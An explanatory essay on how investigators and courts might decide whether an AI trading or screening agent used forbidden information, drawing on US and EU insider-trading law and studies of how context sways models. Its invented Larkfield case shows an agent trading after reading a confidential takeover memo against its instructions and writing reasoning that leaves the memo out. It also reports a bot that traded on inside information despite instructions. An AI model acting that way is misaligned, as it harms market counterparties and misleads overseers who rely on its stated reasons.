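# Determining whether an AI agent's decision relied on information it was forbidden to use

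## The question and a worked case

Forbidden information is information that a rule says must not influence a given decision, whether or not the decision maker can see it. Companies, courts and regulators have long had to enforce such rules on people, and they now have to enforce them on AI agents, which are programs that take actions on someone's behalf. When an agent can see forbidden information and does what that information favours, it is hard to tell whether the information influenced the decision, because the agent may also have had other good reasons to do the same thing.

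A trading agent may come across material nonpublic information (MNPI) about a security, meaning nonpublic information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and then trade that security. An agent that screens job or loan applications may read an applicant's sex or ethnic origin, each a protected attribute under many countries' laws, and then reject the applicant. A model taking a test may find a leaked answer key in its working folder and then answer correctly.

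### What an agent has in front of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues a given text one small unit (a token) at a time. By itself it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, for example to search a folder, fetch a share price or place an order. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model has finished the task. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post for FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types that brokers are beginning to explore. These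 agents analyse the market, devise strategies and make trades, with varying degrees of human oversight.

A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. The model chooses its action using only this text and what it learned in training. The context includes the operator's standing instructions, tool descriptions, documents, the results of earlier tool calls and the history of the exchange. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), what the user typed is usually a small part of the context; much of the rest comes from files, memory and other sources, and Claude now saves memories without being asked.

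Some of this material reaches the model second-hand. When the history grows too long, the software can have the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Agents also write notes to files and read them back later. A main agent may hand part of the work to subagents, each of which can go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary. Anthropic says these summaries are often only 1,000 or 2,000 tokens long. A sentence from a secret document can therefore remain in a summary or note that no longer names its source, even when the document itself is not in the model's context. An agent that browses a folder also sees file names and dates, so even an unopened file may reveal something through a name such as "takeover offer, final".

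### Why the same input can lead to different actions

A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs from identical text can diverge at any token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, at the common default temperature of 1.0. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The inputs they gave the tools, such as search terms, dates and message wording, matched less well, at 0.69 overall and 0.52 on vaguely worded tasks. The models date from 2024 and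 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 26 models from four vendors, reports that consistency also depends a good deal on the model. Most of the differences Yagubyan recorded were harmless, such as a date in another format that still finds the right meeting. But a trading agent's tool calls include the number of shares, and "should the fund buy this?" is a fairly vague task.

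Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that identical inputs can still give different outputs on commercial services because the provider batches requests, replaces low-level code and updates models without announcing it. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading strategies designed by language models, adds tiny rounding differences as a cause and warns that a single divergent trade early on can lead to entirely different later ones. By contrast, *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) describes trading agents whose model ran on local machines under deterministic settings. Identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, in runs weeks apart. Much of the variation therefore comes from how people run the models, and an operator who plans ahead can remove most of it, but an investigator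 who arrives afterwards has to work with whatever set-up was in place.

Suppose an agent with only public documents in its context buys a certain share in six runs out of ten. If it buys after reading a secret memo, the purchase alone is weak evidence that the memo mattered. Running the agent once more without the memo would not help much either, since four such runs in ten end without a purchase anyway. The memo can change the probability of buying, and estimating that probability takes many runs.

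### Exposure, influence and prohibition

Complaints that an agent "used" forbidden information tend to conflate three separate facts. The first is exposure, which means the information was available to the agent when it decided. Lawyers call this possession when the decision maker is a person. The second is influence, usually called use or reliance, which means the information helped cause the decision. The third is prohibition, which means a rule barred that information from influencing that decision.

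Any one of these can be present without the others. An agent that works out its order from public figures, then opens a secret memo just before sending it, has been exposed to the memo, but the memo may not have affected the order. An agent that buys because of a newspaper report of takeover talks is influenced by takeover news, but no rule forbids it to use that news. The prohibition also applies to particular decisions rather than to a document as a whole. Bankers arranging a takeover routinely work from a memo about it, and their agents may use anything in it for that work, but not to trade.

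Exposure, prohibition and influence also call for different evidence. A good log can settle exposure by showing what the context contained. Establishing the prohibition requires reading the rule. Influence is a causal claim about what the agent would or might have done without the information, and no log records that directly. Some cases are harder to classify. If a subagent reads the memo and reports back only that the share looks attractive, the main agent never had the memo in its context, yet the memo may be the whole reason for the purchase. Whether that counts as exposure depends on whether we treat the two as a single agent, which seems sensible for this purpose.

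### Why insider-trading law had to ask about use

Insider trading, in US law, is buying or selling a security on the basis of material nonpublic information (MNPI) in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid* (Horwich) sets out the two theories courts rely on. Under the classical theory, company insiders owe shareholders a duty either to disclose what they know or not to trade. The misappropriation theory covers anyone who takes confidential information from a source to whom they owe a duty and secretly trades on it. In a typical complaint, brought in June 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, alleges that a retired footballer made about $2.7 million from corporate secrets on a partner's work laptop (Romero, 2026, *SEC sues over $2.7 million in alleged insider trades from partner's laptop*).

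The difficulty lies in the words "on the basis of". Horwich gives the example of someone who has decided to trade at tomorrow's market price, then learns a secret about the company, and trades as planned. This trader had the secret but would have made the same trade without it. The situation is plausible, because people with access to secrets also trade for ordinary reasons, such as paying a mortgage or rebalancing a portfolio, and a court has to decide whether such a trade breaks the law. Horwich thinks that it should not, but concedes that possession is much easier to prove than use. Some US courts apply a use standard, under which the information must have played a causal part in the trade, while others accept knowing possession. The SEC's own rule, from 2000, sets an awareness standard, under which trading while aware of the information is enough, subject to listed defences. As of July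 2026, when Michael, Griswold and colleagues reviewed the law for the firm Skadden in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, no reported case had dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model.

### Trading agents reach the public in 2026

Such a case has become more likely because trading agents became an ordinary consumer product in 2026. The US broker Public began rolling out its agents on March 31, followed by Robinhood on May 27, the crypto exchange Coinbase on June 11 and SoFi in late June (Finder, *Is agentic trading safe?*, 2026). At first, Robinhood's customers had to connect their own agents, which could then place orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood (2026) stated in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". In the last week of September, the company gave all of its roughly 29 million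 customers access to built-in agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers had by then opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents they connected themselves, and that it remains unclear who is liable when something goes wrong.

On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, a letter with 13 questions about these products. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, call the output of such systems "unpredictable, difficult to reproduce, and difficult to audit". They ask about transaction logs, record-keeping and whether particular models can comply with securities law, including its anti-fraud rules. They do not mention insider trading, perhaps because most retail investors never see MNPI. But the footballer's alleged source was a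 laptop at home, and an agent with access to a household's files or email could come across MNPI without anyone looking for it. The SEC had until July 31 to answer, but the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, reported finding no public reply by August 13.

### A constructed case

The following case, including its names and figures, is invented. An investment firm runs a portfolio agent on a commercial language model. The agent has to decide whether the firm's fund should buy shares in Larkfield, a listed maker of industrial pumps. Another department of the firm is advising a company that plans to take over Larkfield, and the department has promised to keep the plan confidential. Someone in that department has mistakenly saved a memo about the takeover in a folder that the agent can search. The memo gives the planned offer price, which is 30% above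 the current share price, and the date of the announcement, which is two weeks away.

The agent searches for "Larkfield" and gets back four documents: the latest quarterly results, which are good; two analysts' notes, one of which recommends buying; and the memo. All four enter its context in full. Its standing instructions forbid it to use confidential deal material in any trading decision. It writes a page of reasoning about the results and the valuation, without mentioning the memo, and orders 20,000 shares nine minutes after the search. Two weeks later the bidder announces the offer and the price jumps.

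The misfiled memo is the most plausible part of the case. Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination", where agents take in material from several live deals through a shared knowledge base and can then retrieve one client's secrets while working for another.

In the Larkfield case, the agent was clearly exposed to the memo and clearly forbidden to use it, but it is uncertain whether the memo influenced the purchase. The results were good and an analyst recommended the share, so the agent might well have bought it without the memo. Whether anyone at the firm broke the law is a separate question. Insider trading requires intent to deceive or, according to most courts, at least recklessness. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for that state of mind in the people who gave the system its data and supervised it, not in the model.

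An investigator at the firm might hold four kinds of evidence. The log records which documents the search returned, which tool calls the agent made and when it sent the order. A broker would probably have a less complete record. Robinhood's support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent then did, but an outside agent may have read a great deal that never passed through the broker's systems. The investigator may also have the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. In this case, the chain of thought is the page about results and valuation, which can be read as an honest account or as one that omits the main reason for the order.

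With an AI agent, unlike a human suspect, the investigator can also remove the memo from the context (researchers call this ablation), return the agent to the same point and run it again as many times as the budget allows. This only works if the firm kept the full context and the provider still offers the same version of the model. An unannounced update would spoil the comparison. The agent's past trades also indicate its habits. This purchase looks ordinary if the agent has usually bought after results as good as Larkfield's, but the memo is harder to rule out as an influence if the agent has never before put so much money into a company of that size.

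## The view that exposure is enough

The quickest way to settle the Larkfield case is to treat the purchase as a violation because the agent was exposed to the memo and forbidden to trade on it, whether or not the memo influenced the purchase. US securities law takes roughly this approach to human traders. Defenders of the approach argue that anyone who knows a valuable secret will inevitably use it, and that use is too hard to prove for a workable rule to depend on it. The second claim could be true even if the first is false.

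### Teicher and the idle secret

The classic statement of the view comes from Judge Altimari (1993), in *U.S. v. Teicher*, a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Victor Teicher ran an investment firm that bet on takeovers. From December 1985 to March 1986, Michael David, a lawyer at a firm that advised bidders, told Teicher about deals its clients were considering. On February 21, for example, David phoned to say that a textile company would bid for Avondale Mills. Teicher ordered 20,000 shares that day but could get only 3,500. He bought more the following week and sold everything when the bid became public, for a profit of about $37,000.

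The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for the defendants to have traded while knowingly in possession of the secrets. The government did not have to prove that they had traded because of them. On appeal, Teicher and a co-defendant objected that under this rule a jury would convict someone like the trader in Horwich's example, who learns a secret and then carries out a plan made beforehand.

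*Insider Trading* (Neumann, 2001) explains why this did not persuade the court. Earlier decisions had required only a loose connection between the deception and the trade. The duty to disclose or abstain applies to any insider who holds the secret, whatever they intend to do with it. Requiring proof of causation would also make it hard to tell legitimate trades from illegitimate ones. The court also doubted that a trader could hold such knowledge without using it, writing that, unlike a loaded weapon, material information "can not lay idle in the human brain".

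The reasoning behind that phrase is better than the phrase itself. Learning a secret can lead someone to start a trade, change its size, or go ahead with a purchase they would otherwise have dropped because of public news. An unchanged plan therefore does not prove that the secret had no effect, because the trader might have changed the plan without the secret. In the Larkfield case, the agent might have bought some shares even without the memo, but the memo might still have affected how many it bought.

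All of this was an aside, however, because the court found that any fault in the jury instruction was harmless and so did not need to choose a standard. In 1998, two other appeals courts required proof that the information had been used, in *SEC v. Adler* and *United States v. Smith*.

### Rule 10b5-1 and its exceptions

The SEC had held since 1978 that possession of material nonpublic information was enough. In August 2000, its release *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* introduced Rule 10b5-1 to settle the disagreement. The rule's current text, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines trading "on the basis of" such information as trading while aware of it. According to FindLaw's *SEC Clarifies Insider Trading Rules*, the standard reflects the SEC's belief that traders inevitably use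 inside information they are aware of.

The exceptions are hard to reconcile with that belief. When the SEC proposed the rule, it described them as situations where it would be clear that the trader had not used the information. So the SEC did care about use, but it would accept only a few kinds of proof of non-use.

The main exception protects trades arranged before the trader became aware of the information. The trader must show that they had already signed a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written trading plan. The arrangement must fix the amount, price and date, include a formula or computer program that determines them, or leave the trader no further influence over the trades. The trade must then follow the arrangement. Changing the amount, price or timing counts as adopting a new plan, and a trader who hedges against the planned trade loses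 the protection.

A fixed trading program written before the memo arrived could qualify, but a language-model agent that reads new documents every day probably could not, at least if it can change its orders in response to them.

The original rule set no waiting period between adopting a plan and making the first trade. The SEC added one in amendments published in the Federal Register on December 29, 2022. A company's directors and officers must now wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other people must wait 30 days, and the company itself has no waiting period. Directors and officers must also certify in the plan that they are not aware of any MNPI. If an executive did have MNPI at the start, it will often have become public or out of date after a few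 months.

The case of Terren Peizer shows why the SEC wanted the delay. Peizer, founder and former chief executive of the health care company Ontrak, sold about $20 million of its shares through such plans between May and August 2021. According to the authorities, he had negative information about Ontrak's largest customer while he was selling (The Standard, *SEC drops insider trading suit against ex healthcare executive pardoned by Trump*). In June 2024 a jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two of insider trading. A year later the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $5.25 million fine and forfeit more than $12.7 million. The Department of Justice's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced* describes the case as the first insider-trading prosecution based only on these plans. Thousands of executives rely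 on them (Gerut, 2025). Peizer's lawyer told Gerut that the trial evidence showed no insider trading and that Peizer would appeal.

President Trump then gave Peizer a full pardon in January 2026, though it did not undo any fines or restitution already paid (Willkie, 2026). On August 7 the SEC announced that it was dropping its parallel civil claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, adds that the SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position in any other case. Dunshee also considers a repeat of these facts unlikely because of the 90-day wait. Neither the pardon nor the dismissal changed the rule. A plan still protects a trader only if the trader signed it before learning the inside information, so a dispute over a plan depends heavily on what the trader knew that day.

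### Why companies choose a strict rule for themselves

Robert Miller, a law professor at the University of Iowa, defends the awareness standard on different grounds in *Market Practices and the Awareness/Use Problem in Insider Trading Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. No US securities law requires public companies to have an insider-trading policy, but most have one, as do most financial institutions, law firms and accounting firms. These policies almost always forbid employees to trade while they possess MNPI, whether or not they use it. Many also bar senior staff from trading from about two weeks before the end of a quarter until two business days after the results come out, and require them to ask a compliance officer before each trade at other times.

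Miller argues that companies do this because they want to avoid even the appearance of wrongdoing, and because sophisticated parties dislike disputes about anyone's state of mind. Employees accept the restrictions in return for pay. He concludes that courts should apply an awareness standard, since the law should give such parties what they would have agreed to. Some district courts still do not apply one, particularly in criminal cases.

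This is good evidence of what companies want from their own staff, but weaker evidence of what the law should punish, because missing a profitable trade is much less serious than going to prison. Miller also treats it as obvious that employees who trade while holding MNPI are almost always using it, and offers no data. But his argument about what is lost when a trade is blocked applies well to AI agents. An agent has no mortgage to pay or career to lose, so a firm that stops it from trading gives up only the trade.

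### Keeping the information out of an agent's context

For an AI agent, the exposure view requires the operator to keep forbidden information out of the agent's context. If the information gets in and the agent then makes the decision in question, the rule has been violated, whatever the agent's reasons were. An investigator needs only a complete log of what the model received before it acted, including summaries, notes and anything its subagents read. Under this test, an investigator would find a violation in the Larkfield purchase within minutes.

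The rule needs to distinguish what an agent could have read from what it did read. An unopened memo in a searchable folder cannot affect an order, except perhaps through its file name. It seems sensible to treat the agent's access to the folder as a failure of the barrier, and the memo's entry into the agent's context as the violation.

US law already has something like the first half of this. Brokers and investment advisers must maintain policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of MNPI, and Michael and colleagues point out that the SEC can act against a firm with weak barriers even if nobody trades. They expect this duty to pose a more direct risk to firms that use AI than an insider-trading charge would. However, the policies only have to be reasonably designed, so one leak through a well-built barrier is not automatically a breach.

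Rule 10b5-1 contains a similar exception for firms, which can escape liability if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent illegal trading. The word "individual" is hard to apply when an AI agent made the decision. In the Larkfield case, the firm could say that nobody on its trading side had seen the memo, and a regulator could reply that the agent that chose the trade had read it in full.

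In July 2026, Michael and colleagues suggested that financial firms extend the traditional barriers between departments to AI systems. Firms might separate data by deal team, issuer or contractual restriction, limit which models and users can reach each part, encrypt restricted data separately, and require approval before a model can use sensitive material for trading or research. They should also record where each restricted data set came from, when it arrived and which securities it affects. The barrier must work in both directions, because an employee on the trading side could otherwise learn a secret by questioning a model on the banking side. The lawyers considered written instructions to the model useful but possibly insufficient, citing a 2023 experiment in which a bot reportedly traded on inside information despite instructions not to. They also recommended audit trails and tools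 that explain a model's decisions, but warned that these explanations may not help where knowingly possessing the information is enough for liability.

A strict rule is less burdensome when applied to agents than to people. A banker who has read the memo cannot forget it and has to stay out of Larkfield shares until the news is public. With an agent, the firm can start a fresh copy with the same public documents and no memo, and let that copy decide. This works only if any saved notes and summaries the copy can use also omit the memo's contents. It does not work if someone has trained the model on the confidential material, because a new context does not remove information from the model itself.

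### Whether models leave information idle

The Teicher court made a claim about human brains. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, September 2026) tested a similar claim on language models by examining whether a passage changes a model's decision even when it gives the model no good reason to change it.

The main experiment used 24 everyday choices between a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the model received a made-up report about unrelated organisations. One version described new procedures that seemed fine and then failed, and the other described procedures that kept working. Neither mentioned the arts centre, and nothing told the model to follow the report. For comparison, the researchers also asked each question without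 a report. They tested eight models, five that anyone can download and three commercial, and sampled ten answers to each version of each prompt, varying the format and the order of the options.

The table gives the percentage of answers in which each of four models chose the less cautious option, and the average for all eight models.

| Model | No report | Report of failures | Report of reliability |
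|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40 | 40 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 1 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43 | 7 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 1 | 83 |
| Average of all eight | 43 | 19 | 69 |

The largest shift, almost 50 percentage points, was in GPT-5.6 Sol after reports of failures. Every model's majority choice differed between the two kinds of report. The commercial models answered without reasoning first, but reasoning may not have helped them. When Zheng and colleagues let one of the downloadable models, Qwen3-32B, reason before answering, the effect of the favourable reports rose from 31 points to 55.

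Any added text might shift a model's answers, whatever its content. The researchers checked this only in a second set of tasks, in which five models read real Reddit opinions about housing, energy or working arrangements. These tasks also tested neutral passages, such as an explanation of the difference between an apartment and a condominium. Opinions on housing and energy moved the models clearly further than neutral text on the same topic. For remote versus office work, the results were too uncertain to show whether opinions had a larger effect. The main experiment had no neutral passages, but its two reports had opposite effects, which are hard to explain by added text alone.

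The product tasks had a correct answer, unlike most of these choices, where a cautious reader might reasonably take a hint from a report of failures elsewhere. The model had to pick the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. One task required a charger with at least 65 watts of output, and the cheaper of the two chargers supplied only 60. When the researchers added reviews of irrelevant details, such as the packaging, the probability of choosing the wrong product rose from 9% to 20% across the five downloadable models. Reviews that criticised the wrong product raised this probability almost as much as reviews that praised it. In another experiment, stories from unrelated settings raised the models' acceptance of false claims about wind power from 14% to 28% but barely changed their acceptance of true claims.

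Reminders helped a little. An instruction to evaluate external information critically cut the average effect of the reports of failures by about 37%, though this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Part of the apparent improvement came from the models becoming more cautious even when there was no report. The instruction did not reduce the effect of the favourable reports. A request to stay objective narrowed the gap produced by opposing Reddit opinions by 15% to 20%. Delivering the reports as the result of a tool call, as an agent would receive them, did not reliably remove their influence.

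None of the passages was forbidden, and the models had no instruction to disregard them. The tasks were also short, whereas an agent may read many documents between reading a memo and placing an order. Even so, a memo that gives the price and date of a takeover is far more relevant to a purchase than packaging is to a charger, so it would be surprising if the memo usually had no effect.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, May 2026) comes closer to a real prohibition. Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it in any way, and asked for a short story. A model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular secret word. Guessing would be right half the time. No story contained the secret word, but the reader picked correctly 79% of the time for stories by Llama 4 and 78% for stories by Claude Opus 4.6.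 In the Opus story for "lighthouse", an old man climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Stricter instructions made the models overcorrect. When Holtzman and West told them to avoid every theme connected with the word, most wrote so far from it that the reader was wrong much more often than right. When the secret word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety. A trading agent might similarly turn down a share it would have bought on public information alone. This would generally not violate insider-trading law, which requires an actual purchase or sale. In hiring or lending, though, a refusal is itself a decision and could harm the applicant.

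The leak disappeared when the researchers asked for a short joke. Opus told the same joke, about atoms making up everything, for 11 of the 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays revealed the secret for only one of the five models tested. Single words and creative writing are very different from takeover memos and share orders, but the jokes show that a model can leave information unused. A secret can have little influence on an output that would be almost the same whatever the model knew. This is similar to the case of an agent that rebalances a portfolio by a fixed formula, whereas an agent that decides freely whether a fund should buy Larkfield is closer to a model writing a story.

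### Innocent decisions and planted secrets

The most common objection to the exposure view, which Teicher raised, is that it punishes people for what they would have done anyway. The experiments support both the objection and the rule. Without a report, GPT-5.6 Sol took the cautious option about half the time, and after reading about failures it did so almost every time. Roughly half of those cautious choices could therefore be expected even without the report. Information can have a large average effect and still leave many individual decisions unchanged.

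Defenders of this view can reply that the exceptions protect anyone who planned ahead, and that a firm whose agent has seen forbidden information can run another agent that hasn't. This is a fairly good answer for trading. It also works for tests, since if a model opened the answer key, the examiner can discard its result and set new questions. It works much less well for protected attributes, because an agent that reads loan applications will often see a first name and can usually guess the applicant's sex from it. If exposure alone were the violation, almost every decision would break the rule.

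Another objection is that a strict rule gives power to anyone who can pass on a secret. Verstein (2018), in *Insider Tainting*, describes how people can share inside information to stop the recipient from trading. The investor Mark Cuban owned 6.3% of the internet company Mamma.com when its chief executive told him in confidence about a plan to issue new shares. Cuban complained that he could no longer sell, then sold anyway, which may have saved him $750,000. He said he had already planned to sell. It took him nine years to clear his name, and he succeeded by showing he had never promised to keep the secret.

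The managers of Mamma.com had reasons to want Cuban to stay, though Verstein does not claim to know that this was why the chief executive called. The same move could block a hostile takeover or remove a rival bidder. Verstein reports that Japan amended its securities law in 2014 to deal with the problem.

Insider trading usually requires a breach of duty as well as exposure to inside information, and receiving an unwanted message does not create a duty. But US rules on hostile takeovers are stricter, and generally bar people who know of a planned bid from trading until it begins, even if they never asked to know. Cautious investors may also avoid trading because they fear a long investigation, whatever its outcome.

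AI agents are easier to expose to forbidden information than Cuban was, because anyone who can email an agent, upload a file to its folder or publish a page it will read can put information into its context. If exposure alone barred an agent from trading, a competitor could stop it with one message. The operator can screen incoming material, keep suspicious documents away from the agent that trades, and restart that agent with a clean context. But an operator could also look at what the exposed agent decided and restart it only if they disliked the decision. The information would then influence the trade through the operator's choice, even though the agent that placed the order had never seen it. To prevent this, a firm would have to restart every exposed agent automatically, before anyone saw its decision.

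## The view that use must be proved

The opposing view is that the wrong lies in taking advantage of a secret, not in merely holding it. If the secret made no difference to the trade, it gave the trader no advantage. On this view, an investigator who has shown that the Larkfield agent read the memo must still show that the memo helped cause the purchase.

### Why a causal link might be necessary

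Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the statute behind most US insider-trading law, makes it illegal to "use or employ" a deceptive device. Horwich argues that a person who trades while merely aware of a secret has not used anything, just as someone who has the manual for a machine but repairs the machine without looking at it has not used the manual.

Another argument for requiring proof of use is fairness. In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reasoned that an insider who ignores a secret decides with the same incomplete information as everyone else. The other party would have got the same trade, at the same price, from an insider who knew nothing. The court was responding to the SEC's argument that an insider who knows a secret always has an edge over the people on the other side of the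 trade, who decide with less information.

*Scienter Potentia Est*, Nelson's 2025 note in a Fordham University law journal, gives a sympathetic version of the trader who already had a plan. An employee intends to sell her shares on Friday to make a down payment on a home, learns during the week that a competitor is about to buy the company, and sells anyway. Takeovers usually raise the target's share price, so selling before the announcement probably costs her money. She would still be liable under an awareness standard because she had no written trading plan.

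The same reasoning applies to other kinds of forbidden information. A pupil who finds the answer key after finishing a test has not cheated. If a lender knows an applicant's sex but would have refused anyone with the same income and credit history, the applicant's sex was not the reason for the refusal.

The argument is most convincing when the trader's decision was final before they learned the secret. It is weaker when the trader could still have changed or cancelled the trade, which was the difficulty in the leading case.

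### Pegram's truck

Harvey Pegram was a founder and director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. On September 14, 1989, he attended a board meeting where, according to the SEC, the chief executive said that the company's largest customer would end or sharply reduce its orders. Between September 19 and 26 Pegram sold 20,000 shares. On October 6 the company announced that orders had fallen, and over the next two trading days the share price dropped from $3.63 to $2.63. The SEC calculated that Pegram had avoided $17,625 in losses.

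Pegram said that he had planned the sale before the meeting, to buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. He had some evidence for this. His broker swore that they had discussed selling 20,000 shares on September 1, and the company's general counsel had approved a sale on August 4 and again on September 16. Pegram also kept almost 98% of his shares. An agreement with the underwriters had stopped him from selling for 120 days after the company went public, and his broker had told him that this period would end on September 14, the day of the board meeting. We would therefore expect him to sell soon afterwards whether he had planned the sale earlier or decided on it because of the meeting.

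The trial judge ruled for Pegram without a trial. The SEC appealed, arguing that his reasons for selling were irrelevant because he had known the secret when he sold. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court rejected that argument in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* (1998), named after another defendant. Section 10(b) and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit fraud and deception, and the court thought that a possession test would sometimes punish people who had deceived nobody.

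The court also found that the SEC had changed its position. In 1961 the agency considered a trader's claim to have been following an earlier plan, and rejected it only because the evidence was poor. In 1971 it required the inside information to be a factor in the decision and allowed the trader to show otherwise. It adopted the possession test in 1978 without explaining why. Even so, the court called the choice "difficult and close", and conceded that the SEC would often struggle to prove what a trader had been thinking.

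Its solution was to treat possession as strong evidence of use. Once the SEC proves that an insider held the secret and traded, a "strong inference" arises that the insider used it, and the SEC needs no more direct evidence to make its initial case. The insider can then offer evidence that the secret had no causal connection to the trade. The jury weighs all the evidence and decides whether the insider used the information.

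The court accepted Pegram's argument about the law but ruled against him on the appeal. It called the evidence of his plan strong, but said a jury could still find that the secret had hastened the sale or affected the price he was willing to accept. It sent the case back for trial, and Horwich reports that the SEC and Pegram then settled, so no jury decided that question.

Under *Adler*, a trader who would have sold anyway may still have used the secret information to choose when to sell and at what price. In the Larkfield case, the firm would also have to explain the size of the order and why the agent placed it nine minutes after the search.

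The same case involved a second set of sales, in November 1992, after Pegram had left the company. For these, the SEC had to infer that he knew about an accounting fraud there. He had made a 72-second call to a director who had just learned of the fraud, and about 15 minutes later his wife phoned their stockbroker with a sell order. The Eleventh Circuit allowed a jury to infer from this timing that Pegram knew of the fraud, and from his knowledge that he used it. A good log can show directly that an AI agent had forbidden information, but whether the agent used it must still be inferred.

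### Smith and the criminal standard

Richard Smith was a vice president of a software company, PDA Engineering. In June 1993, knowing that sales were well below forecast, he sold all his 51,445 shares. In July he sold short another 35,000, shares he did not own and hoped to buy later at a lower price. He had told a colleague in a voicemail that he would short the stock because he knew it would fall once the company released its earnings forecast. When the results came out in August, the price dropped about 38%. A jury convicted him on eleven counts.

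The trial judge had told the jury that the inside information had to be a "significant factor" in Smith's decision, though not the only one. Smith objected that this was too weak, while the government argued that it was too strict because prosecutors should not have to prove causation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the instruction and the conviction. It held that prosecutors must prove the trader used the information, but only as a significant factor in the decision. The judges worried that a possession test would come close to making insider trading a strict liability crime, one that requires no guilty state of mind, when a conviction could at that time bring ten years in prison.

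They also refused to adopt the inference from *Adler*. In a US criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, and the Constitution does not allow a presumption that makes the defendant disprove one. FindLaw's *Insider Trading Liability* notes that both sides had asked the court to reject the inference, Smith because his case was criminal and the government because it wanted the simpler possession test.

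The court did not think its rule would make prosecutions much harder. It gave the example of someone who has never invested before, learns a secret, and the next day spends a large sum on options that pay off only if the share price rises well above its current level. Unusual trading patterns or unusually large trades could also show use. Smith's own case supports the point, since the jury convicted him without hearing the voicemail recording. A co-worker had guessed the colleague's voicemail password and recorded the message, so the trial judge excluded the tape as an illegal interception.

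Courts that require proof of use differ on how much use is enough. Horwich cites a 2014 civil case in which the judge told the jury that it could find for defendants who "would have made the exact same trade" without the secret. This is a but-for test, which depends on whether the action would have happened without the information. At the trial of the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, the secret had to be a factor, "however small". Suppose the memo led the Larkfield agent to buy 20,000 shares instead of 19,000. The agent would not have made the exact same trade without the memo, and the memo was at least a small factor, but a jury might still decide that it was not a significant one.

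### A presumption that evidence can rebut

The middle position is a presumption of use, under which the court infers that the accused used the information from the fact that they were exposed to it and acted, unless they show otherwise. How much this helps an investigator depends on whether the accused bears a burden of production, which means having to offer some evidence, or a burden of persuasion, which means losing if the jury remains undecided.

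In *SEC v. Lipson* (2002), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, shifted only the burden of production. Lipson claimed he had sold shares in his company as part of an estate plan, made two years earlier, to pass wealth to his son. According to Nelson, some evidence of such a plan was enough to put the question to a jury. The court added that a trader may have two purposes, and that a legitimate one does not excuse an illegitimate one. Some commentators object that if the accused has to offer only some evidence of an innocent motive, the presumption differs little in practice from the rule in *Smith*. This seems right whenever a trader has a plausible story, though the presumption matters more when the trader has none.

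European Union law presumes that insiders such as directors who trade while holding relevant inside information have used it, but they have the right to rebut this. The EU's Court of Justice stated this rule in December 2009, after a Belgian court asked whether trading while holding inside information was enough for a violation. The question came up on appeal in a case about Spector Photo Group, a listed Belgian company. In August 2003 Spector had bought its own shares for an employee option scheme, shortly before publishing news that raised the price. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and the executive who placed the orders €20,000. The Court of Justice considered the rule compatible with the presumption of innocence because the accused can contest it. It also said that regulators must read the prohibition in light of its purpose of preventing unfair advantage, so some trades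 by people with inside information remain legal.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, states the presumption for any person or company that holds inside information. The regulation also covers changes to existing orders. If the Larkfield agent had placed an order to sell, then read the memo and cancelled the order, EU law would presume that it had used the memo. US insider-trading law would generally not apply to the cancellation.

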